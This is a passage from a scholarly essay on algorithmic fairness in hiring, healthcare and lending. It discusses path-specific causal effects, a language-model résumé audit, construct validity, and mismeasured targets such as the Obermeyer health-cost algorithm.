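Suppose applicants to the repair company from one group score 0.6 points higher on the repair test than applicants from another, and 0.4 points higher on a postcode index. Group membership causes both differences. True performance is 0.5 times the test score plus chance, and the postcode has no effect on it. The model's score is 0.5 times the test score plus 0.2 times the postcode index. The effect along each path is the group difference in the feature times the feature's weight in the model.

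| Path | True performance | Model's score | Score with a weight of 0.7 on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the repair test | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Through the postcode | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total gap | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

If the list permits the test and forbids the postcode, the original model passes on the test, because the effect through that path is 0.30 in both the model and true performance, but it fails on the postcode. Raising the weight on the test to 0.7 increases the model's effect through that path to 0.42, while the effect in true performance stays at 0.30. The model then over-uses a permitted feature and fails under both weak and strong necessity, since both require the two effects to be equal.

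An auditor who looked only for forbidden features would miss this. If the company deleted the postcode and kept the weight of 0.7, the gap would grow from 0.38 to 0.42, and all of it would run through the feature everyone had approved.

Over-use can be unintentional. Suppose supervisors rate the favoured group half a point higher for the same work, and the company trains the model on those ratings but leaves out group membership, as the law encourages. If the groups are equally large, and within each group the two features are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting weights are about 0.57 on the test and 0.04 on the postcode. The test now carries 0.34 instead of 0.30, because both features partly stand in for the missing attribute.

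Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, describe the same mechanism in lending. Some clerks set interest rates by salary and race. A model trained on their decisions, but without race as an input, weights the applicant's zip code in proportion to its correlation with race. They warn that a permitted path can become a means of discrimination if its influence has no limit.

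The equality rule also fails a company that gives the test less than its full predictive weight. Lowering the weight to 0.3 would shrink that path to 0.18, and the rule requires 0.30. Disparate-impact law allows an employer to use a job-related test but doesn't require the employer to give it full predictive weight, so the rule makes more sense as a legal standard if 0.30 is a maximum.

### Language models that score résumés

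*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applied this approach to language models that screen résumés. Earlier audits often put different names on the same résumé. This breaks the natural link between, say, sex and years of experience, so those audits could not measure indirect effects, which depend on that link. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 artificial résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They drew sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, estimated experience from a long-running household study, and took names from official records.

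They tested four language models on text and four models that read images, all released in 2025 or earlier. Each model scored every résumé from 0 to 100 for fit with a job description. There were 120 cases, covering five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes (sex and race) and four models per format. The permitted path ran through education and experience, and the forbidden path, which they call *redlining*, ran through name and address. The table gives some of the effects of being male rather than female, in points.

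| Occupation and model | Total | Education and experience | Name and address | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Accountants, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 2.02 | −3.05 | 3.37 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | 1.63 | −0.78 | −0.88 |
| Labourers, InternVL2-8B, with photograph | 7.16 | 0.19 | −0.39 | 7.36 |

For the teachers, only the total effect and the effect through education and experience differ reliably from zero, so a defence of business necessity might cover the whole gap. The developers' total is close to zero because men gained through their qualifications about as much as they lost in other ways. Someone who compared only average scores would see nothing to investigate. Direct and indirect effects offset each other like this in 6 of the 120 cases. In 53, the effects through the permitted and forbidden paths both differed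 reliably from zero.

The direct effects that Yu and colleagues report in 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph need more caution. They conclude that the models infer an applicant's sex or race from other details and act on it. But these résumés state neither attribute, so sex and race can affect the score only through details such as the name, and an effect through the name is indirect by definition. Part of the "direct" effect may come from the analysis, which sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral. A model reads the actual name, and some "neutral" names are still more common among women. It is also hard to separate the effect of sex from that of the name, because few men have typically female names.

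Adding the two columns together is safer. For the accountants, 3.37 and −3.05 sum to about 0.3 points in men's favour outside the permitted path, compared with 2.0 points along it. For the developers, the sum is about −1.7, so the hidden disadvantage to men remains.

Photographs open a direct path because they show a person's apparent sex directly rather than through the measured variables. Adding them noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, labourers, the total effect was 0.07 points without photographs and 7.16 with them.

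*PopResume* has no measure of how well the applicants would do the job, so it cannot test for over-use. It can show that Llama's gap between male and female accountants runs mostly through education and experience, but not whether the work justifies a difference of 2.0 points.

### The list is an input

The method takes the list of permitted paths as given and does not determine who should draw it up. Plečko and Bareinboim write that "societal consensus and legal requirements" usually determine the list. The definition of a resolving variable also depends on what people accept as non-discriminatory.

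Two of their own examples show how much the result depends on the list of permitted paths. Both use data on COMPAS, a tool that the private company Northpointe sold to Florida courts to predict whether people will reoffend. In the 2023 paper, an imaginary court permits differences that run through age and sex but not those that run through criminal history. COMPAS fails because criminal history raises the predicted risk for non-white defendants by 7.7 percentage points, and the court permits no difference along that path. In *Mind the Gap*, the imaginary court permits criminal history as well. Using the earlier paper's figures, the 7.7 points would then be compared with 5.1 points, the difference in actual reoffending along the same path. COMPAS also shows a direct effect of race of about 6 points, so it fails under either ruling.

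*PopResume* treats education as a qualification for all five occupations, including construction labourer. Permitting education without evidence of its connection to the work assumes what the employer is supposed to prove. Duke Power lacked such evidence in *Griggs*. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is one of several plausible ones and that an auditor can substitute another.

That flexibility is the best reply to the objection. No formula could supply the list of permitted paths, but writing the list down makes a dispute more precise. Two people who accept the same diagram but disagree about COMPAS can see that they disagree about whether to permit the path through criminal history, and they can work out how much of the gap depends on that path.

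### Features that carry both skill and past disadvantage

Marking a whole variable as permitted or forbidden works badly when it has both permitted and forbidden causes. A count of past offences reflects both what a person did and how heavily the police patrolled the neighbourhood. The repair test could have the same problem. Suppose only 0.4 points of the 0.6-point gap reflect skill, and the other 0.2 arise because the test uses an expensive brand of washing machine that applicants from one group have rarely seen. If job performance depends on skill alone, the gap in performance is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, but the test still adds 0.30 to the gap in scores.

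The equality rule would detect this, provided the company measures performance properly. The company could then draw a finer diagram, with skill and familiarity with the brand as separate variables, and permit only the path through skill. Plečko and Bareinboim's method extends to such diagrams, although they warn that the number of paths can grow quickly. The company would also have to measure skill and familiarity separately, for example by testing applicants on several brands.

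A more detailed diagram does not help if past disadvantage reduced the skill itself. Suppose the local apprenticeship scheme turned away one group for years, so that the group's members are less practised at repairs. The test measures their skill accurately, and the equality rule permits the entire difference. The law has mostly accepted this too. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court mentioned the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools, but did not treat it as a reason to forbid job-related tests.

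Forbidding the path through the test would make predictions of performance much less accurate. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) calculate how much accuracy is lost when a path is closed, and in their linear example part of the loss comes from differences between individuals in the same group. Those differences would account for most of the loss here. With two equally large groups and a standard deviation of 1 within each, more than nine tenths of the variation in performance that the test explains lies within the groups. A company that dropped the test to remove the gap between the groups would mostly lose information about how individuals within each group differ.

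### Whether sex or race is a separate cause

All these calculations treat the protected attribute as a cause that an analyst can change while holding other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that this makes sense for sex or race. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a diagram represents a distinct mechanism, which an intervention could change without altering the rest. Without modularity, splitting an effect into paths has no clear meaning.

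Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what being Catholic *is*, just as having departments and students is part of being a university. They call such relations *constitutive*. A causal diagram might instead have arrows from "Catholic" to these practices and beliefs. Modularity would then require the category "Catholic" to keep its meaning and all its other effects even if every Catholic began attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can reject the Pope's authority, but they claim that the category would become a different one if its defining practices changed.

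They argue that sex works the same way. In the Berkeley diagram, an arrow runs from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait that existed first and then produced a taste for some subjects. On their account, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social category. The path through the department therefore carries part of what makes sex discrimination wrong, so an analyst cannot excuse it as a separate mechanism. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) makes the related complaint that methods based on permitted paths still switch race between white and black at the top of a diagram and keep only the effects that travel along the "fair" paths.

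Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, has told other critics of modularity that an intervention can be meaningful even if nobody could carry it out. His reply addresses a practical concern, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is conceptual. They compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion and so reveals little about how water behaves.

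Kilbertus and colleagues had already suggested intervening on proxies instead of the attribute itself, which avoids part of the problem. An auditor can change the name on a résumé, run the model again and compare the model's scores, without any theory of what race is. This works especially well for a trained model, because it tests reliance directly. However, this method does not show whether a gap in test scores between two groups counts as an effect of ethnicity.

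The technician example does not need that claim either. If 0.6 and 0.4 are just differences between the groups' averages, the model's gap is still 0.38, with 0.30 from the test and 0.08 from the postcode. The company can still detect over-use by comparing the model's weight of 0.7 with the 0.5 that performance supports. But it could no longer say what would have happened to an applicant if their ethnicity had been different, so it could not distinguish indirect effects from confounded ones.

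Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept this arithmetic and still object to the word "permitted". They want to argue about what it means to belong to a group and which practices wrongly act on that meaning. At Berkeley, that would mean asking why women so often applied to the most competitive departments and whether the university could justifiably ignore the reasons.

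## The view that purposes and reasons decide

The fourth view is about what justifies putting a path on a list of permitted paths. On this view, whether a feature is legitimate or spurious always depends on what the model is for and on the reasons that the people responsible for the model can give to those it affects.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang ask what would be wrong with a pneumonia detector that relied on the metal token in an X-ray. Someone could object that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, that the model will fail at other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose the disease this way, or that the model will harm patients. To find out which of these objections researchers raise, they searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts. They developed their categories from 65 papers, then applied them to another 222.

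| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Papers (of 287) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a paper could give several grounds. Few papers (4 percent) use the statistician's definition, but that does not mean researchers reject the causal view. Many papers in the top row express its central idea, that a link should survive a change of circumstances, without using causal theory. For example, Bell and Wang put the definition by Arjovsky and colleagues in that row.

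Nobody can apply the four common grounds without first deciding what the model should do. Bell and Wang show this for relevance with a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The photograph shows a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, and is labelled "tench". Researchers would usually count only the fish as relevant. The standard task allows one label per picture, from a list of 1,000 that includes "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". If the label were "angler", the hands and the pose would be relevant too, so their irrelevance depends on which labels people chose for the list.

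The other grounds depend on similar choices. No rule generalises to every possible set of data, so researchers have to decide whether "new data" means photographs from another city or from another continent. The appeal to what a human would do relies on people seeing alike, but psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. It is also hard to reconcile with the aim of building systems that outperform people.

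A correlation can be true and stable and still do harm. Many abusive posts online mention minority groups, so a filter that learns this link may also remove posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. But researchers often treat a correlation as spurious merely because it involves a sensitive attribute. In a widely used set of celebrity photographs, 95 percent of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to also use gender. Bell and Wang doubt that this does much harm.

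A survey of how researchers talk cannot prove that no better standard exists. A defender of the causal view could reply that most researchers are being careless, but would still have to decide which changes leave the task the same.

Purpose can change whether a model's reliance on a feature is legitimate, even when the model stays the same. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a lender that predicts which borrowers will default. The lender could use the prediction to set interest rates that cover its risk. A predatory lender could use the same prediction to find people in underserved communities who will accept a higher rate than their risk justifies. The features and accuracy are the same in both cases, and anyone can see what is wrong with the second use without looking at the model.

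### What the coach owes the runners

A purpose does not justify using a criterion that has no sensible connection to it. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish two kinds of arbitrary decision. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies the rules inconsistently, or because it follows a consistently applied rule that has no good reason behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is arbitrary in the second way. Automation makes decisions more consistent, but it can't provide a good reason for the rule they follow.

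Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan then consider a harder version of the example, in which the only supplier of sneakers makes every size below 8 in red and every larger size in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Blue sneakers now reliably indicate speed for as long as the supplier keeps its colours, but choosing runners by colour still seems foolish. They point out that the coach may have no way of knowing whether these conditions hold. Even a coach who did know would struggle to justify the choice to a fast runner with small feet, who could reasonably ask why nobody had timed the runners.

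American companies are often free to make badly reasoned decisions, provided they don't break discrimination law. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that when a decision matters enough, the decision-maker still owes the people affected a justification, out of respect for their interests. Their being able to apply elsewhere does little to weaken this duty. The duty is weaker when the stakes are low. For example, a bank that uses odd patterns to detect credit card fraud bears most of the cost of its mistakes, since American law generally limits the customer's liability to $50.

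Some reasons for excluding a feature have nothing to do with prediction or causation. A death in the family can cause financial hardship, which can make a driver more likely to claim on their car insurance after a minor accident. The link is predictive and plausibly causal, and it could last indefinitely. Yet many US states limit insurers' use of such events, on the principle that people should not pay for misfortunes they could not control. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody could apply this principle to every characteristic, because most, such as income, depend partly on choice and partly on luck.

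*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the coach's rule. Journalists tested a tool that scores job applicants from video interviews. When they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face, the score went up considerably. Nothing else in the video had changed, so the test shows directly that the tool relied on these features. Narayanan argues that such tools demean applicants even if they treat every group alike. Vendors often let outsiders audit their products for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance.

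### Two demands for an explanation

DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, considers a strict rule for decisions about people, under which every property is "guilty until proven innocent". A decision-maker may use a property only if someone knows in detail how it leads to the outcome and knows this mechanism is ethically neutral. The causal view requires the link between property and outcome to be stable, but doesn't require anyone to understand or approve of it.

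DeDeo's example is a scholarship committee that finds that physically fit students do better later. Fitness might be a sign of persistence, which the committee could fairly reward. But fit students may also have grown up near playgrounds, in wealthier families whose better connections may explain the students' success. DeDeo suggests a way to catch a committee that is rewarding wealth instead of persistence. If handball shows as much persistence as squash, the committee should not prefer a squash player from Manhattan to a handball player from the Bronx.

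By the same check, if the repair company's model raises applicants' scores for restoring old radios, it should raise them by a similar amount for mending neighbours' phones.

DeDeo accepts that under such a rule more borrowers might fail to repay their mortgages and more crimes might go undetected, much as the presumption of innocence lets some guilty people go free. DeDeo also allows an exception. If two groups of transplant patients tend to suffer different complications, doctors can use that knowledge to choose the best candidates in each group without knowing why the groups differ. The exception is sensible, but it makes the amount of explanation required depend on the purpose.

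*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, places a narrower duty on employers. In its fictional case, a police department uses a model that adds 1.8 points to an applicant's predicted performance if their favourite song by a certain pop singer is "Try Everything". The court can't see what this has to do with solving crimes, but it gives the department a chance to explain. The department might show, for instance, that fast songs motivate officers to exercise, and that fitter officers catch more suspects. If instead being motivated leads officers to like fast songs, the department could measure motivation directly.

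The employer must provide the explanation because it controls the data and the model. This duty arises only when an algorithm produced the model and the model disadvantages a protected group, so it might not cover the bookshelf. The fictional court also rejects validation by correlation alone. It accepts content validity because a work sample leaves little room for a disguised measure of group membership, and construct validity because construct validation identifies the quality that links the test to the job.

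This is a proposal for changing the law. A review on the legal website Jotwell notes that the lack of an explanation is not a factor in current discrimination doctrine. The proposal does have a precedent in lending guidance that a US bank regulator issued in 1997. The regulator would accept a variable in a credit score if it had a statistical link with repayment and "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on Title VII would let an employer rely on a plausible connection without evidence, whereas Grimmelmann and Westreich want evidence as well.

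### Stories made up afterwards

People are very good at inventing explanations. Selbst and Barocas discuss a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. It was the wolves, which seems obvious because wolves live in snowy places, but an explanation for huskies in the snow would have convinced them equally well.

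Vendors can defend the features of hiring models in the same way. One company linked installing a new web browser to staying longer in a job, and an executive there suggested that people who install one are informed consumers who make active choices. A vendor could defend the use of the bookshelf by saying that readers are curious and that curious people learn quickly. Neither explanation is absurd, but explanations like these are so easy to produce that having one does little to show that a model's reliance on a feature is legitimate.

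A company can test an explanation, however, because a true one has consequences beyond the correlation it explains. Suppose the repair company's radio restorers get ratings 0.4 points higher than other technicians, and the company says this is because they understand circuits. It can compare restorers with other technicians who score the same on a good circuits test. If the gap falls to 0.05 points, that supports the explanation. If it stays at 0.4, the hobby must matter for some other reason, perhaps because supervisors like people who share their interests. If the company has too few radio restorers to tell, it also has little evidence that the hobby matters at all.

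A useful feature is harder to judge when nobody knows why it is useful. In one study that Selbst and Barocas describe, a model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical knowledge was enough to show that something was wrong. Patients with asthma survived more often because they went to hospital sooner and received faster, more focused treatment. If the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead, doctors would have had no ready explanation. Selbst and Barocas argue that it would be wrong to dismiss the link for that reason alone, because a feature can be "strange, but legitimate".

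They make the same objection to Grimmelmann and Westreich. Musical taste might predict good police work through some innocent quality nobody has thought of, and a court that presumed otherwise would throw out a valid model. They add that a model as a whole can be job-related, as disparate-impact law requires, even if none of its features has an obvious connection to the work.

The objection is right that a missing explanation doesn't prove a feature is bad, but someone still has to decide whether to use the feature in the meantime. If the police exclude it, they could miss out on some good officers, but keeping it could mean rejecting applicants for their group membership by proxy, and those applicants have no way to find out. That is a fair reason to put the burden of justifying the feature on the employer when it disadvantages a group, and to be more lenient with a diagnostic model that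 doctors can check against patient outcomes.

Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document how they built the model. The record would cover what they wanted to achieve, why they chose the target and the data, which alternatives they rejected, and how people use the scores. Outsiders could then compare those choices with law and policy. Such a record would often reveal more than a list of features, but it would not tell a rejected applicant why old radios counted.

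### Redescribing the task

If the purpose decides which features are legitimate, whoever states the purpose can make almost any feature legitimate. A developer whose cow detector relies on grass can say the detector was meant to find pastures. The repair company can say it wants technicians its supervisors will rate highly, and then anything that predicts the ratings belongs to the task, including the supervisors' prejudices.

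Redescribing a model's task causes problems when other people are relying on the old description. Farmers who bought a cow detector will notice if it cannot find a cow in a barn, and they will not be satisfied with a pasture detector instead. Job applicants have much less power to object, because they are not the customers and seldom know what the model is supposed to measure.

Employment law gives them some protection because its standard is the actual job, which usually exists before the model does and which outsiders can observe. In *Griggs*, white employees without diplomas were already doing the work satisfactorily, and Duke Power could not have changed that fact by restating its aims. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* would rely on a job analysis for the same purpose. An analyst who spent a week with the repair technicians would see them tracing faults and talking to customers, and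 would find that pleasing the supervisor was a small part of the work at most.

It also helps to fix the purpose early. The police department in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* trains its model to predict an index that combines case closures, supervisors' evaluations, civilian complaints and an exam. The department had adopted the index years before to settle a discrimination case about promotions, so it could not have chosen the index to suit the model. The repair company could get some of the same protection by writing down what it means by a good technician before training its model.

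The law's answer is incomplete because employers decide what their jobs involve. Kim, whom Grimmelmann and Westreich quote, observes that courts tend to defer to employers about which skills a job requires. If the repair company told its technicians to sell extended warranties, features that predict sales would become related to the job. The company would at least have to change the work, which is harder than changing a sentence in a court filing. But some changes to the work are easy. A new rule that technicians must reach urgent jobs within 20 minutes would immediately make living nearby related to the job, and a court would not ask whether the business needs the rule unless the rule disadvantaged a protected group.

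The duty to give reasons can fill some gaps in the law because it lets people challenge the purpose itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that in consequential cases, decision-makers must explain how the target relates to "goals that all stakeholders can agree on". Bell and Wang mention a similar proposal for testing models, in which parties with differing interests, including the intended users, help define the conditions a model must handle.

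Employers and applicants want different things, so they can't be expected to agree completely, but people can often agree on a goal even when they dislike the result. An applicant who fails the bench test can still accept that a repair company needs people who can mend washing machines. The company would find it much harder to persuade applicants that it needs people who share its supervisors' hobbies.

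## Whether the fault lies in the feature or in the target

People who agree on a goal can still train a model on a target that measures it badly. Under the predictive and causal views, a feature's legitimacy depends on its link with the target, so neither view gives a reason to reject the target itself. Construct validation and the purpose-based view start with the question of whether the target measures the right quality.

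A model can therefore go wrong in two places. The table gives a real case for each combination.

| | Feature reliably linked to the target | Feature not reliably linked to the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Target roughly measures the construct** | Rank-based measurements that predict which search algorithm will do better, even on stretched landscapes | Signs of the hospital in X-rays, used to predict pneumonia |
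| **Target mismeasures the construct** | Past medical spending, used to predict future spending in place of illness | Ability tests at a paper mill, checked against vague rankings by supervisors |

Tanaka and colleagues studied the search algorithms, and Zech and colleagues studied the X-rays. The pneumonia labels were imperfect too, but the network's more serious fault was its reliance on signs of which hospital each X-ray came from.

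### Rankings at a paper mill

The Albemarle Paper Company ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where it reserved the skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to pass two tests of general ability, the Beta (nonverbal) and the Wonderlic (verbal). Few Black workers passed, and a group of Black employees sued the company. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist for a study to show that the tests were related to the work. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill, and company officials then ran the study unsupervised.

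The study compared test scores with supervisors' opinions of 105 employees, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors compared each employee with the others in the group and decided who "did a better job", even when the employees did different jobs. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court called this standard "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". Nobody could tell which qualities the supervisors were judging, or whether they were all judging the same ones. A correlation between test scores and their rankings therefore did not show that the tests measured ability to do the work.

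The link between the tests and the rankings also varied between groups. Scores on the Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in three of the ten groups, scores on at least one version of the Wonderlic in seven, and the combination that applicants had to pass in only two. The Court took this as a sign that the tests might suit some jobs and not others. But each group had only about ten people, and in a group that small a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in eight. The results would probably have varied even if the tests worked equally well for every job, so the study gives little evidence about whether they did.

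Better evidence came from the company's own workforce, where several white employees in high-ranking jobs could not pass the tests. One had scored 8 on the Wonderlic, which had a pass mark of 18. The Court also objected that the study covered experienced workers in senior jobs, while the company gave the tests to young applicants for junior ones. It held that Albemarle had not proved its tests were job related and sent the case back to the trial court, which could let the company use them provisionally during a new study.

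A year later the Court was less demanding about targets. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it accepted a written test for police recruits because scores correlated with performance in police training courses. Training scores are more precise than a supervisor's impression, but they can measure the wrong thing. A reading test may predict how well recruits do in the classroom but not on patrol.

### Contamination and deficiency

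Personnel psychologists call the target of a validation study the *criterion*, and it can fail in two ways. *Criterion contamination* means the target reflects things outside the construct, while *criterion deficiency* means it leaves out parts of the construct. A familiar source of contamination is a supervisor who knows an employee's test score and rates the employee accordingly. Albemarle avoided this because its supervisors did not know the scores.

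Suppose that good work at the repair company consists equally of speed and lasting repairs. Supervisors see how fast a technician works, but not whether the machine breaks down again a month later. They also give higher ratings to people they like. If the ratings depend equally on speed and likability, and speed, durability of repairs and likability are unrelated and vary by the same amount, the correlations are as follows:

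| Quality | Correlation with the rating | Correlation with good work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Making repairs that last | 0 | 0.71 |
| Being liked by the supervisor | 0.71 | 0 |

A model that could observe all three would predict the ratings perfectly by relying on speed and on being liked, but the correlation between its scores and good work would be only 0.5. More data would not help, because the model would already have learned the ratings correctly.

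If restoring old radios is a good sign of who the supervisor will like, removing that hobby from the model's inputs makes the model worse at predicting ratings but better at finding good technicians. When no input indicates who the supervisor likes, the model's scores correlate with good work at 0.71. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce the harm from a contaminated target by removing a feature. Removing features can't fix a deficient target, because the ratings give the model no evidence that lasting repairs matter.

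### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The product used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

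The researchers compared the scores with patients' health as well as their costs. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

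The model was good at the task its makers had set. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care for the same needs. In a diagram, cost has two causes:

illness → cost ← access to care

Any feature that reflects a patient's access to care, such as past spending, helps predict future cost and would pass the tests for shortcuts. It works on new patients. Access affects cost, since better transport to the clinic would lead to more visits and larger bills. The link is also unlikely to be specific to one hospital, because the manufacturer found the same bias in its national data on 3.7 million patients. But when the aim is to find the sickest patients, relying on such a feature moves people who struggle to get care further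 down the list.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same inputs to see how much the choice of target mattered. The table shows who scored in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
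| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients without changing the features. Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who actually enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random at each score level.

The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. That result comes from a trial on existing records, and in 2019 the improved product was still being planned. Two of the researchers returned to the case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer,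 2021) and argued that bias from a mismeasured target is harder to detect than other kinds.

Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the health system wanted. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system's real goal may have been to save money, regardless of who was sickest. In that case the target matched the goal, and the objection is to the goal. But total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on routine care. A health system that cared only about its budget should have predicted avoidable costs, and would then have selected noticeably more Black patients.

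### Experience that counts against applicants

A hiring study seems to show the opposite fault, a reasonable target with a bad feature. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, linked a large American insurer's sales records to its applicant-tracking system, which stores and filters job applications. The insurer hired 10,765 agents between 2022 and 2025. The target was whether an agent reached a set level of sales, and the main analysis covered the 10,362 agents who had reached it or had enough time to do so.

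For years, the insurer's recruiters had required insurance experience. Among agents whose profiles contained keywords for that experience, 28.0 percent reached the sales level, compared with 33.7 percent of the others. The gap was larger for licence keywords: 24.9 percent of agents with them reached that level, compared with 33.1 percent of those without. After Shafiq corrected for the number of tests, none of the 3,597 individual keywords predicted success, and 30 predicted failure.

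Shafiq founded and runs the company that sold the insurer a competing way to score applicants, which is a reason for caution. On agents hired before 2025, that company's overall score had an AUC of 0.518, slightly worse than the 0.558 for keywords combined with where the applicant came from. The study covers only one insurer. The share of agents who reached the sales level also fell from 41.5 percent for those hired in 2022 to 21.1 percent for those hired in 2025, so any keyword that became more common over time would appear to predict worse sales performance. This decline can't fully explain the result for insurance experience, which also appeared among agents hired within 2023 and among those hired within 2025.

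A more serious problem is that the data include only people the insurer hired. Suppose half of all applicants interview well. Of those, 35 percent would succeed without experience and 40 percent with it. Of the applicants who interview badly, 15 percent would succeed without experience and 20 percent with it. If the insurer hires everyone with experience, but hires people without it only if they interview well, 30 percent of its experienced agents succeed and 35 percent of the others. Experience appears to reduce the chance of success, although it raises that chance by 5 percentage points in both groups of applicants.

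A model trained on such records would learn to give experienced applicants lower scores. Under the predictive view, this is legitimate only if the pattern holds among all applicants, and data on hired agents can't show whether it does. The study is good evidence that the insurer's keyword filter needed testing, but weaker evidence that experience is a disadvantage. A keyword also measures what someone wrote on a résumé, and Shafiq suggests that applicants who list many skills may be padding their résumés.

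The target has problems of its own. Agents hired in the first quarter of the year reached the sales level 36 to 38 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 29 percent for those hired in the third quarter. Sales figures may therefore partly reflect the season, though they are more objective than a supervisor's opinion. They also don't show whether customers bought policies that suited them.

### Evidence that separates the two faults

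In principle, a developer can use two checks to tell whether the fault lies in the feature or in the target. Keeping the target and changing the setting should expose an unstable feature. Keeping the same people and measuring the construct in another way should expose a bad target.

Simply changing a feature and watching the score does neither. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct. They then added a known bias, raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. After training models on numerical summaries of the applications, they swapped names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Their formula for the average advantage of appearing male is, with their estimates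 filled in:

advantage = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

When b is 1, appearing male adds about 1.2 points. When b is 0, it subtracts 0.67 points, even though the target is correct by assumption. Isley and colleagues suggest that the summaries missed qualities that matter for admission and are related to gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. When b is about 0.37, the two faults cancel out. An auditor who swapped the indicators of gender would then find no average difference and might wrongly conclude that the target was fair.

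The same ambiguity affects the Amazon résumé tool, which penalised words such as "women's". Most accounts blame biased hiring decisions in the training data, but the penalty alone is not enough to show this. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could have learned the same penalty from fair decisions if its inputs left out relevant qualities related to gender.

A second measure of the construct is stronger evidence if its errors differ from the target's. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect check on health costs, because people who rarely see a doctor also receive fewer diagnoses. The results for blood pressure and blood sugar are more convincing, because those measurements depend less on what a doctor chose to write down. The repair company could compare supervisors' ratings with the share of repaired machines that break down again within six months.

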